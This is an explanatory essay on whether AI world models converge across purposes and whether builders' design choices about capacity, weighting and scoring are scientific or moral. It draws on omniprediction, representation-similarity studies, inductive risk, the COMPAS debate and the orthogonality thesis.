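Most methods for building omnipredictors rely on multicalibration or something similar, and multicalibration implies that forecasts are right on average. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that omniprediction itself doesn't require forecasts to be right on average.

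A meadow below three sluice gates can illustrate their example. Each gate is open half the time, independently of the others, and the meadow floods when an even number of gates is open, which happens on half of all days. No weighted sum of the gates' positions is correlated with flooding, so a constant forecast of 50% is an omnipredictor against all such sums, for convex losses that don't change too steeply.

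Now suppose a new predictor forecasts 100% on days when the meadow floods and 50% on all other days. Each forecast is either unchanged or closer to the truth, and Casacuberta and colleagues prove that moving forecasts towards the truth in this way never raises any user's expected loss, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 75%, and an insurer who added up its forecasts over 100 days would expect 75 floods instead of 50.

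This predictor is a perfect source by Blackwell's standard, because anyone who knows how it behaves can read "50%" as "no flood". It misleads only people who treat its numbers as actual probabilities. Omniprediction protects them when they make a separate decision each day, but not when they add up forecasts.

The proof assumes an outcome that the rules in the comparison class can hardly predict. Such outcomes exist for many simple classes. The proof doesn't mean that omnipredictors are usually biased in practice, since builders who use multicalibration avoid the problem.

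Some users may want a stronger guarantee. Before adopting a forecast, the ferry operator might use it to simulate outcomes and estimate how much better acting on the forecast would be than following an existing rule. *Loss outcome indistinguishability* requires such estimates to be nearly correct for every loss and every rule in the class. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this guarantee does require a form of calibration. It also requires forecasts to be right on average when cases are weighted by the rules in the class.

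### What the guarantee takes as given

An omnipredictor leaves the loss open, but somebody has already fixed the outcome, the data and the comparison class.

Which purposes a forecast can serve depends on the outcome it predicts. A fruit grower who worries about frost gains little from even a perfect forecast of storms. The builders also have to define a storm. If it means gusts above 60 kilometres an hour, the forecast may suit a large ferry but not a rowing boat that is unsafe at 30. They could instead forecast the whole range of wind speeds. Gopalan and colleagues extend their method to such outcomes by dividing the range into many small classes, but the bound on a user's shortfall grows with the number of classes, and the number of scores may grow too.

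The guarantee is about average loss, so the data mixture still acts as a set of weights. The guarantee can also cover smaller groups if the builders list them in advance, but it gets weaker as a group's share of the data shrinks. Suppose α is 0.001, the rules' outputs are never larger than 1, and the loss changes no faster than the action does. Gopalan and colleagues' theorem then limits the shortfall to 0.002 over all days. For a group that makes up 1% of the days, the limit is 0.4, which is almost no protection when the loss runs from 0 to 1. The predictor might still do well on that group, but the theorem doesn't ensure it. Giving the group a larger share of the data would lower the limit.

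A forecast only has to do as well as the best simple rule in the comparison class, which can be far from the best possible. In the meadow, a constant forecast of 50% does as well as any weighted sum of the gates' positions under convex losses. Yet someone who acts on it will be wrong half the time, while someone who knew the full pattern would never be wrong. Expecting a flood whenever at least two gates are open would be wrong only a quarter of the time, but that rule falls outside the class because it applies a cut-off to a weighted sum.

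The choice of comparison class can favour one user over another even when both care about the same outcome. Suppose one instrument can separate days with a 10% chance of a storm from days with a 30% chance, and another can separate days with a 40% chance from days with a 60% chance. The first would help a farmer whose threshold is 20%, and the second would help a ferry operator whose threshold is 50%. If the model has room for only one instrument's readings, the builders have to choose between them. Either forecast could still be an omnipredictor for its own comparison class.

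## Whether good world models converge whatever the goal

The farmer and the ferry operator want different forecasts, but both forecasts depend on the season, the position of storm fronts and the way the hills steer the wind. If most of a good world model is shared knowledge like this, builders with different purposes will use most of their capacity in the same way, and their values will affect only how they use the rest. Premise (3), that different choices serve different purposes, would still be true, but it would matter much less. Supporters of this view also expect scale to help, because a larger model has room for more of the knowledge that only some purposes need.

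### Summaries that different learners should share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the world contains *natural abstractions*. Most details of a thing affect only its immediate surroundings, and a few summaries capture its effects on things far away. For example, the position of one gas molecule makes no difference across the room, but the gas's temperature does. Different learners should therefore arrive at the same summaries, whatever their goals.

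Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of this idea exact. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden quantities, called *latents*. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the observations are independent: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
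- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to determine Λ: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are a day of readings from two weather stations, one in the hills and one by the river. If each set of readings alone reveals whether a storm front passed, and the two sets have no other connection, then whether the front passed is a natural latent.

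Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can always work out her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses to explain the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, if and only if hers is natural. If each station's readings alone reveal the front, then Bob's latent must reveal it too, because it fully explains the connection between them. The converse holds because Bob could use either the hill readings or the river readings as his latent. Alice must be able to work out her latent in both cases, so either station's readings must be enough on their own. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

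Goals don't appear in the proof, so it applies to both the farmer and the ferry operator. But a natural latent may contain no information, or may not exist at all. In the original valley, rain and wind are independent, and the only natural latent over the two is a constant, which contains no information. Now suppose rain and wind each occur on half of all days, and 90% of days have both or neither. Then no exact natural latent exists. If Alice uses rain as her latent, someone who sees only the wind is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the rain. If she uses a constant, the 0.53 bits of mutual information between rain and wind are left unexplained.

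A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. With limited capacity, one model may track only rain and another only wind, so their predictions differ. The theorem shows that learners who agree about their observations will share certain concepts, but not that learners with different priorities will come to agree. A natural latent also leaves out anything that only one station can detect, such as a gust at the jetty, which may be what the ferry operator most needs to know.

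### Measuring how alike two models are

Another argument comes from comparing trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They tested this by comparing vision models with language models:

1. Take a set of pictures with captions from Wikipedia. The original test used 1,024 pairs.
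2. For each picture, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly.
3. For its caption, find the ten others that the language model represents most similarly.
4. Count how many of the ten neighbours match, divide by ten, and average over all the pairs.

Two identical models would score 1, and two unrelated ones about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that could handle more tasks were more alike.

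They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealized world in which pictures and words each capture everything about an event. One family of learners then represents two events *a* and *b* with a similarity of

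*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)],

plus a constant. Here *P*(*a* | *b*) is the chance of finding *a* near *b*. If ferry cancellations are four times as likely near a gale warning as they are in general, *K* is ln 4, or about 1.4. The ratio is the same whether a learner sees pictures or words, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues accept that the capacity of each model, and how much information their inputs share, may limit how far two models can agree. Real captions, for example, leave out most of what is in a picture. They also don't claim that models converge whatever their goal. They restrict the argument to systems that have to do well at many tasks, because a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. Consistent with this, they found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, became less similar to language models after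 further training to classify images.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Later studies disagree about how much convergence there is. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. Some measures give wider networks higher scores even on unrelated data. Reporting the best match between any two layers also favors deeper networks, which have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance. To correct this, they shuffled the captions, found a threshold τ that scores for shuffled pairs rarely exceed, and rescaled each score *s* to (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if it was below τ.

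Gröger and colleagues then checked how strongly language models' similarity to vision models correlated with their language ability. The correction reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, a common measure of the overall layout, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models are increasingly alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

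*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The study connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to grow with the models' capacity, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to match too. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links in the pairs it studied merely joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the earlier measure of local neighbourhoods. It also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend when applied to the best of many layers. It is therefore still unclear whether overall layouts converge.

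The most relevant test for users with unusual needs is by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026). In *Back into Plato's Cave*, they repeated the neighbour test for one vision model and one language model with far more pictures and captions to choose from.

| Items to choose from | Overlap, ten nearest | Overlap, single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

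In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles it contains, so the two models easily agree. In a large collection, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they rarely match. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size.

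Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to this change in scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer to the original. The drop still matters here because users' needs often differ in this kind of fine detail. The farmer and the ferry operator can agree that a day is stormy and still need to know different things about the storm.

Some of Koepke and colleagues' other results favour convergence. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of models with the same kind of input still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. One such pair was DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and the vision half of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Models with different training objectives can therefore learn much of the same fine detail, although almost four in ten neighbours differed even at the highest overlap.

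Scale also increased convergence less than expected. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved on reasoning and knowledge tests. The earlier trend partly continued when they measured ability with tests closer to predicting text. Longer captions increased similarity only up to about 100 to 250 words, so information missing from the captions can't explain all of the remaining difference.

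It is also unclear why models agree where they do. Koepke and colleagues point out that models trained on overlapping internet data should share broad categories anyway. If so, some of the convergence may come from developers choosing similar data mixtures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that these similarity scores can't distinguish a genuine representation of the same thing from a spurious correlation.

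### Agents that succeed at many goals

The third argument comes from *General agents contain world models* (2025), in which Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that does well at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability *P* of each transition, with an error of at most

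√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. For example, someone could ask a ferry program to make 100 crossings and achieve either "at most 30 rough ones" or "more than 30 rough ones", using its first action to show which it is aiming for. A competent program will aim for the more likely result. Repeating the request with other numbers shows where the program switches, and the switching point gives the approximate probability of a rough crossing.

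The error limit falls as the agent handles longer goals. The table gives the limit for an agent with δ = 10%.

| Sub-goals (*n*) | Event with a 50% chance | Event with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 101 | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

This result is the strongest theoretical support for convergence. Two agents that both meet the condition must have models close to the truth, and so close to each other, even if their developers built them for different purposes. The result resembles Grimm and colleagues' proof that only the true model is value equivalent for every policy and value function.

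The condition is demanding and may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

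The theorem requires much less accuracy about rare events, as the table shows. With 101 sub-goals, an agent could treat an event with a 1% chance as impossible and stay within the limit. The limit rules this out only once *n* exceeds about 220, or about 22,000 for an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent with imperfect success or a limited horizon may not need to learn some unlikely transitions.

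### Agents with narrow goals

Suppose the ferry operator's program can achieve any goal that involves wind and crossings, but none of its goals involves rain. Rain and wind are independent in the valley, so the program can be perfect at its job without containing any information about rain. A program for cutting hay could be equally good at its job without containing any information about wind. Each program must have a good model of what its goals depend on, but the two models need not have anything in common.

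Agents whose goals extend only to the next step may need even less of a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, nobody can recover any useful estimate of the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent has to choose the action most likely to succeed, but it can do so without estimating the probability of success.

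In this argument, then, models converge because agents must handle a wide range of goals, which takes capacity. An agent whose model has room for rain or wind, but not both, can't succeed at goals that involve both, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem shows what a general agent must model, but not that a finite agent can be general in a world as complex as ours. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

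They also assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which real agents don't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

### A world that is always larger than the learner

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) suggests that models may never have room for everyone's needs, even if their capacity keeps growing. Amii (2023), the Canadian institute that hosted an earlier talk by Javed, summarizes the hypothesis as the idea that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. On such problems, the agent couldn't represent the best way to act even with unlimited data. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that a small agent in a big world has to take in, keep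 and discard the right information.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gives a reason this could be true of an agent of any size. An agent is part of its world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states this idea mathematically. It treats the agent as a small program running inside an unbounded computation, much as a pattern can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. However large the agent is, its environment is larger. The paper also defines a measure, *interactivity*, which is high when an agent keeps behaving in new ways that it can learn to predict. An agent with a fixed capacity has to divide it between more complex behaviour and better predictions,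 and an agent that stops learning falls short of the highest possible interactivity.

That shows that an agent can't model everything, but not that it needs to. Interactivity rewards an agent for constantly finding new things to learn, so naturally the agent never has enough capacity. A program that only has to run one ferry safely might reach a point where a better model wouldn't change any of its decisions.

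Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, shows how limited capacity can prevent agreement. In this model, a learner tries to identify the true state of the world from *N* possibilities, using an endless series of noisy signals, but has only *M* memory states to record its beliefs. Learners almost always identify the true state, and therefore agree, when *N*/*M* is small, but when it is large, the best strategy can be to ignore some possible states of the world, especially unlikely ones or those with weak evidence.

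Two such learners can then disagree forever, even if they see the same signals. Suppose two colleagues are each confident of their own ability and use their limited memory to learn about the other's. If their joint project keeps failing, each will blame the other. Leung shows that even learners who start with the same beliefs can disagree permanently if one has more memory than the other. Ignoring some states can also be best when all the states are equally likely and equally easy to detect. The evidence then gives no reason to ignore one rather than another.

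### If models share a core but differ on rare detail

The measurements and proofs both allow for models that share common structure but differ on rare or fine detail. For example, Koepke and colleagues compared how a vision model and language models ranked the similarity of ordinary photographs and their captions. When they used only the three strongest directions in each model's representation, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75. Adding the remaining detail lowered the correlation to 0.55, although that detail was not just noise.

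If this pattern is general, most early improvements to a world model will help almost everyone, and builders' priorities will matter mainly for later ones. That weakens premise (3) considerably for people with ordinary needs, but much less for people whose plans depend on rare events, because a model that weights errors by frequency neglects those events first.

Convergence can also make omissions harder to notice. If different companies train on similar data, their models may all leave out the same rare facts. Comparing the models would then show close agreement, and a user who needed those facts couldn't get them by switching to another model.

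Larger models can learn facts that appear less often in their training data, so scale reduces the number of people affected. But if there are always rarer facts, even a larger model will miss some, and its builders will still have to decide whether to make exceptions for any of them.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The convergence studies compare models that differ in their inputs, training methods and size. A better test would be to train pairs of models with the same capacity and access to the same data, but for different purposes, such as farming and river transport. Researchers could then group the test questions by how often their subject appears in the data, and measure how much each model outperforms the other on questions relevant to its own purpose. Repeating this at several sizes would show how the gap changes with model size.

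If scale solves the problem, the gap should shrink towards zero for both common and rare questions, until nothing either user needs is left out. If the world is always too big for the model, the gap should close for common questions but reappear for rarer ones that still affect people's decisions. The Apple researchers' finding that larger training runs did best with less selective data suggests that purpose matters less as models grow. But they measured success on standard benchmarks, which contain few of the rare questions on which the two views differ.

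The answer may also depend on how many purposes a model has to serve. With enough capacity, it could serve a fixed list of purposes, such as the needs of one farmer and one ferry operator, without any conflict between them. But no finite list covers every possible user, and somebody has to decide who is on it.

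## Whether the design choices are scientific or moral

Whom a limited model should serve seems to be a moral question, and how to score its errors seems to be a technical one. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the two kinds of question can be separated. Their dispute is about neutrality in justification, meaning whether people can defend a design choice on grounds of truth and evidence alone.

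### How sure is sure enough

Both sides accept that scientists use values to pick research topics. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set that point aside and argued that values also enter when scientists draw conclusions:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that it is probable enough.
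4. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only when its probability is above 99%. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. The evidence can supply the probability but not the threshold. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

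Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose there is a 98% chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician might want 99.9% before inoculating a child, while a vet might want only 95% before inoculating a pet monkey. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is safe, she gives the wrong verdict for one of them. Jeffrey concluded that she should report the probability and let the physician and the vet decide. Omnipredictors apply the same division of labour to trained models.

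Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 98%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. His answer works fairly well for a forecasting program, which can output 98% without anyone accepting that the number is exactly right. But someone still has to judge whether the program is reliable enough to release, and that depends on how much harm its errors could do.

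### Choices that come before the probability

Scientists also take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas shows this with a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the study, a two-year experiment on rats, in 1978, and it became central to setting safe limits. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree on the difficult cases and settled them by majority vote.

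Pathologists decide how to class borderline growths before regulators see a tumour count. A pathologist who classes them all as harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to rules that are too lax, while one who classes them all as malignant will raise some false alarms, which may lead to needlessly costly rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't fully solve the problem, because the livers of rats given high doses had other visible damage that could reveal the dose.

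Douglas limits how scientists may use values. When a slide is unclear, a pathologist may consider which mistake would be worse, but she may not judge a growth harmless because she wants dioxin to be safe.

A follower of Jeffrey can reply that the pathologist should state her policy. If she reports that she classed every borderline growth as malignant, a statistician can allow for that when calculating the probability that dioxin causes cancer. This works for one known policy, but Winsberg argues, in Parker's reconstruction, that nobody can make the same correction for the thousands of modelling choices behind climate models, because different people made them over decades and the effect of each depends on the others.

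### When a model can't hold every probability

Reporting probabilities resolves a conflict over thresholds like the one between the physician and the vet, who can both use the same good estimate. It doesn't decide whether the valley's model should use its capacity to forecast rain or wind, because the farmer and the ferry operator need different probabilities and the model can forecast only one well.

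Parker and Winsberg explain how such priorities can change the probabilities themselves. Ideally, scientists would calculate

*P*(*H* | *e*, *B*),

the probability of a hypothesis *H* given new evidence *e* and all their background knowledge *B*. For a complex system this is usually too hard, so they calculate *P*(*H* | *e*, *B*′) instead, where *B*′ omits some of what they know and replaces some of the rest with a simplified model. Their priorities affect which simplifications they tolerate.

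Suppose the builders' records show that wind follows a sharp fall in the barometer 80% of the time, but they have used all the model's capacity on rain. After a sharp fall, the model gives the long-run average of 50% for wind. If the builders had cared more about the ferry, the model would have given 80%. Their priorities therefore affect the forecast even when the evidence is the same.

This influence differs from wishful thinking, as Parker and Winsberg point out. Caring about wind makes the wind forecast more accurate without pushing it towards calm or gales. The influence also differs from ordinary inductive risk, because nobody has decided whether a false alarm is better or worse than a missed storm.

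Whether Jeffrey's reply holds depends on how the builders describe the 50%. Parker explains that Jeffrey's followers accept that values affect what people investigate, and deny only that values should affect how strongly the available evidence supports a hypothesis. The 50% is correct as the chance of wind given the long-run average alone. But if the builders present it as the best estimate from everything they know, it is wrong because of their priorities.

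The builders of a small model can add a label that explains this, but nobody could write a complete label for a large neural network, because nobody has a full list of what it left out. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* similarly concludes that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable only when choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the results.

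Builders could also apply Jeffrey's idea to the design choice itself by publishing the trade-off between rain and wind and letting the valley council choose. This would move the moral decision from the builders to the council without removing it.

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) rejects the argument from inductive risk altogether because it treats science as a series of tests in which scientists accept or reject hypotheses, which he considers a poor picture of how they reason. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that his objection defeats some versions of the argument, but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal rule can settle. Limited capacity supports their reply, because dividing one bit between rain and wind is a trade-off even if nobody accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

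### Johnson's argument that no algorithm is value-free

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, makes a more sweeping claim. She sets aside biased data and commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could design a value-free learning algorithm. She argues that this is impossible:

1. Any set of data is consistent with many different conclusions.
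2. A learner therefore needs further standards for choosing among them, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted theories.
3. Nobody can cleanly separate the standards that serve truth from those that serve social values.
4. So learning algorithms are value-laden in principle.

Johnson draws two arguments for the third step from the philosopher Helen Longino. The first is about how people justify a standard. Someone who prefers theories that fit accepted ones may be content with society as it is, while someone who prefers novel theories may want to get away from ideas that supported the oppression of women. If social values decide between the two standards, neither choice is purely scientific.

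The second argument is that a standard can take on social values from its setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. Johnson sees this omission as a preference for simplicity, with men as the standard case.

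But the assumption behind the dose was also false, so we can criticise it on accuracy alone. Accuracy helps less in deciding which groups to study separately when a trial can't study them all. The example therefore supports a claim about priorities better than the claim that simplicity itself is a social value.

Johnson's main case is COMPAS, a program that gives US judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it and found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been labelled high risk as white defendants who didn't. Researchers then proved that, in general, such a program can't meet three standards of fairness at once.

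| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People it flags as high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 33% | 14% |
| Share of reoffenders it misses | 25% | 50% |

The program meets the first standard, calibration, because 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend in both groups. But it fails the other two, which require equal rates of false alarms and missed cases. The engineers could reduce false alarms in Group 1 by removing some flags at random, but unflagged people in Group 1 would then be more likely to reoffend than those in Group 2.

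A perfect predictor would meet all three standards because it would make no mistakes. Better predictions can therefore reduce the conflict between the standards, but while errors remain, someone has to choose which one to give up. Johnson notes that both sides in the COMPAS debate appeal to the consequences of errors. Critics stress the harm false alarms do to Black communities that the justice system already treats badly. Defenders reply that judges without such tools would probably be more biased.

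Developers have no reliable records of who commits crimes, so they use rearrests as the prediction target. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a program can predict rearrest accurately and still exaggerate that group's rate of offending.

Jeffrey's reply seems to fit COMPAS well, since the program only provides a score and the judge makes the decision. A judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to offer help. Johnson gives three responses. First, evidence suggests that such scores sway judges. Second, most learning programs automate a decision instead of only reporting probabilities. Third, even when a program reports only probabilities, its designers need standards to produce them. The first two responses limit where Jeffrey's reply applies. Only the third would make it fail in every case, and it depends on the disputed claim that nobody can separate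 scientific standards from moral ones.

### Sterkenburg's answer

Sterkenburg argued in 2024 that a general argument from the limits of data doesn't show that learning algorithms are value-laden. Sterkenburg was more sympathetic in the revised version of December 2025, the basis of an article published in April 2026. In that revision, Sterkenburg called some of the arguments "too quick" but accepted that value judgments always enter in practice.

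Part of the answer rests on Ward's distinction between the causes of a choice and the reasons for it. Every learning algorithm has values among its causes, because somebody thought the project worth doing. This is trivially true, so Sterkenburg looks instead at reasons, which can be motives or justifications. In an example from Ward, a politician who owns a nursing home votes for more generous care for the elderly. His motive is profit, but the vote may still have a good justification, such as unequal access to care.

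Sterkenburg then looks for reasons based on truth and evidence in three settings. The first is Bayesian learning, which combines a general rule for revising probabilities with starting assumptions about the subject. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms a particular kind of crystal. If she already believes that each substance has a single crystal form, she can conclude that other samples will probably form the same kind. She makes that assumption because she thinks it is true. Perhaps nobody can ultimately justify it, but moral values can't justify it either.

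The second setting is the theory of classification, where the dispute concerns *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method does well in every possible world. Suppose a program has to predict whether it will rain on two kinds of day it has never seen. There are four possible pairs of answers. If all four are equally likely, every program gets one of its two predictions right on average, whatever it has learned.

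The philosopher Ravit Dotan argues from these theorems that accuracy alone can't select a theory, and that social values are natural candidates for the additional criteria needed. Sterkenburg objects that the version in the rain example assumes a world in which the past is no guide to anything. Weaker versions still prove that a learner needs assumptions, but those can be factual beliefs about the subject. For example, the builders might assume that storms in the hills usually reach the river. They could be wrong, but their reason for assuming it concerns the weather, not whom they want to help.

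Classification theory also provides a scientific reason for simplicity. Suppose a learner picks whichever of *N* rules makes the fewest mistakes on *n* independent examples. By a standard bound, there is at least a 95% chance that its error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by no more than

2 × √(ln(40*N*) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 examples, the limit is about 13 percentage points for a list of 100 rules and 19 for a list of a million. A shorter list therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it may not contain a good rule. Simplicity here is a condition for proving accuracy, regardless of its social associations.

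The third setting is the digit reader from 1989. Its developers knew from evidence that a stroke looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so they built a network that uses the same feature detectors across the whole image. They also replaced the number of misclassified digits with squared error, because their training method requires a loss that changes smoothly. The evidence didn't require this choice, which they made partly for convenience.

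Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in Johnson's sense. Either way, his answer refutes the claim that apparently scientific reasons are actually social, but builders may still need both kinds of reason.

### One scoring rule over another

Wanting honest probabilities is a purely scientific reason to use a strictly proper scoring rule, but it doesn't favour the Brier score over log loss, or the reverse.

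Log loss has a further scientific justification when a model can represent the true probabilities, because with plenty of data, minimising it estimates the model's parameters about as precisely as any standard method can. This justification is weaker when the model is too small to represent them, which is also when the two rules are most likely to give different results. If the builders then choose log loss because missing a flood would be terrible, their reason is moral. Levinstein's practical reading of scoring rules implies that they should choose in roughly this way.

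### Equal weight for every token

Equal weighting is the default, and there are scientific reasons for it. The log losses of the tokens in a text add up to the log loss of the whole text only if every token has the same weight. Giving some words extra weight can also distort the model's probabilities.

These reasons apply within a text, and they don't determine how much each source should count. Suppose the training data contains far more web pages than ferry notices. Developers could count each notice ten times, much as methods for choosing a data mixture change the weight of each source. As long as the model can identify the source of each text, predicting the true probabilities would still give the lowest loss.

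If the developers used the software's standard setting without thinking about it, no view about web pages or ferries motivated them. But being the default isn't evidence that the setting is right, so the choice isn't neutral in justification. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook on the usual cut-offs for a significant result, such as 5% and 1%, which became standard "without any rigid theoretical justification". Douglas adds that researchers usually take their cut-off from tradition or from a software package.

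Keeping a default still isn't automatically a moral judgment, because developers can choose it for convenience without considering social values, as Parker's climate modellers did when they used code they already had. It becomes a moral judgment when developers know that the default serves some people badly and keep it anyway. Douglas would go further, because she holds scientists responsible for errors whose consequences they could have predicted. On that view, developers who could easily have tested the model on ferry notices are responsible for its errors on them even if they never ran the test.

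### A smaller model for cost

Developers can test their reasons for choosing a small model by asking whether they would still choose it if a larger one cost the same. They might if they have very little data, because a simpler model can then be more accurate. This reason is weaker for modern neural networks, which, as Sterkenburg notes, often predict new cases well even when they are far more complex than the classical theory recommends.

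If the designers would use the larger model at the same cost, then cost is their real reason for using the smaller one. Cost may be a good reason, and even a moral one, though it isn't evidence about the weather. It could be moral because a model that runs on a cheap phone could reach farmers who can't afford anything better.

The same issue comes up in laboratory science. Douglas explains that for a given number of rats, researchers can reduce false alarms about a chemical only by missing more real harms. Using more rats reduces both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study with just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. A model's capacity is often limited by budget too, so the trade-off between rain and wind may exist only because somebody decided a larger model wasn't worth the money.

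Measuring how compression affects a model is a scientific task. Marie and Fujita's tests, for instance, showed that it could hurt a model's Bengali far more than its French. But deciding whether cheaper hardware justifies those losses requires a view about how much Bengali speakers' needs matter.

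## Whether knowledge can grow without changing the system's goals

Builders' values affect what a model learns. If the model is part of a system that acts, what it learns may also affect what the system pursues. The ferry operator's scheduling program began cancelling the wrong crossings because its instructions relied on a "bad weather" score that the new, better weather model no longer produced. More careful engineering would have prevented that. A harder question is whether good engineering is always enough, or whether knowledge and goals are so closely connected that a system can't gain knowledge without changing its goals.

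### What the orthogonality thesis claims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very good at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal.

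The orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone unless they are combined with a desire, but Bostrom doesn't think it depends on Hume. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system could be very good at planning and still lack the ability to understand those truths.

Bostrom cautions that a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that connecting a goal to the system's decisions takes processing power. He also points out that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible but hard to build.

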